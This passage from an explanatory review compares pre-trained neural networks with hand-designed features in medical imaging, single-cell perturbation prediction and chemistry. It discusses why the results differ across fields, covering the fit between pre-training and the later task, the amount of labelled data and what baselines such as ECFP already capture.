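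The clinical facts alone reached 0.771, which leaves little for either kind of image feature to add. Tumour stage already reflects the size and extent of the tumour, and several of the selected radiomics features also measure size. A task in which the images carry more independent information would be a better test of both methods.

Even so, comparable accuracy without an outline would be useful in practice. Schmitz and colleagues still used the tumour's location to cut each scan to a shorter section of the body, mainly to save storage, so someone had to know roughly where the tumour was. They could check whether this matters by giving the network complete scans. The transformer trained from scratch needed a box around the tumour and still had the lowest score of the three image methods. This suggests that with fewer than 2,000 training patients, pre-training or hand-designed features are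 a better choice than learning features from scratch.

### Why the results differ between fields

The match between pre-training and the later task explains much of the pattern. To fill in a hidden amino acid, a network must learn the same couplings that predict contacts in a protein. Filling in a hidden gene depends on learning which genes tend to be active together in undisturbed cells, but two genes can be active together without either affecting the other. A network could therefore learn this task perfectly and still fail to predict what happens when an experimenter switches one of them off. *How Far Can Linear Go?*, a November 2026 paper on perturbations, summarizes earlier benchmarks, including one in which several models designed to predict the effects of perturbations performed close to chance at identifying which gene had caused a given effect.

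Adding suitable information to pre-training can help. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) pre-trained a network with and without existing biological knowledge, and the version with it predicted perturbation effects better in most settings. Like the comparison between the two versions of ChemBERTa, this one keeps the network largely the same, so it is better evidence than a ranking of unrelated models. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that representations derived from written descriptions of genes were particularly good at predicting the most strongly affected genes in one dataset. On a genome-wide dataset, however, correlations between predicted and measured changes were modest for every model.

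The amount of labelled data has a less consistent effect. Many pre-trained networks outperformed raw gene activity with only one labelled cell of each type, as one would expect if pre-training supplies a useful bias. But on molecules, most pre-trained networks did worse than ECFP, even though many of the datasets were small. Scarce data make a bias more valuable only if it suits the task. More data can also reveal a benefit that a small test would miss, as happened for representations based on biological knowledge when they were tested on the larger perturbation dataset.

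The benefit of pre-training also depends on what the hand-designed feature already does well. ECFP records almost all of a molecule's local structure with very little computation, so a network can improve accuracy only a little and won't be faster. Alignments and tumour outlines take much more work for each new case, so a pre-trained network can be worth using there even if it is no more accurate.

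The chemical and medical comparisons do not include the same networks with random weights, a control that was informative for textures. Some of the weaker pre-trained networks in chemistry may therefore get most of their accuracy from their architecture.
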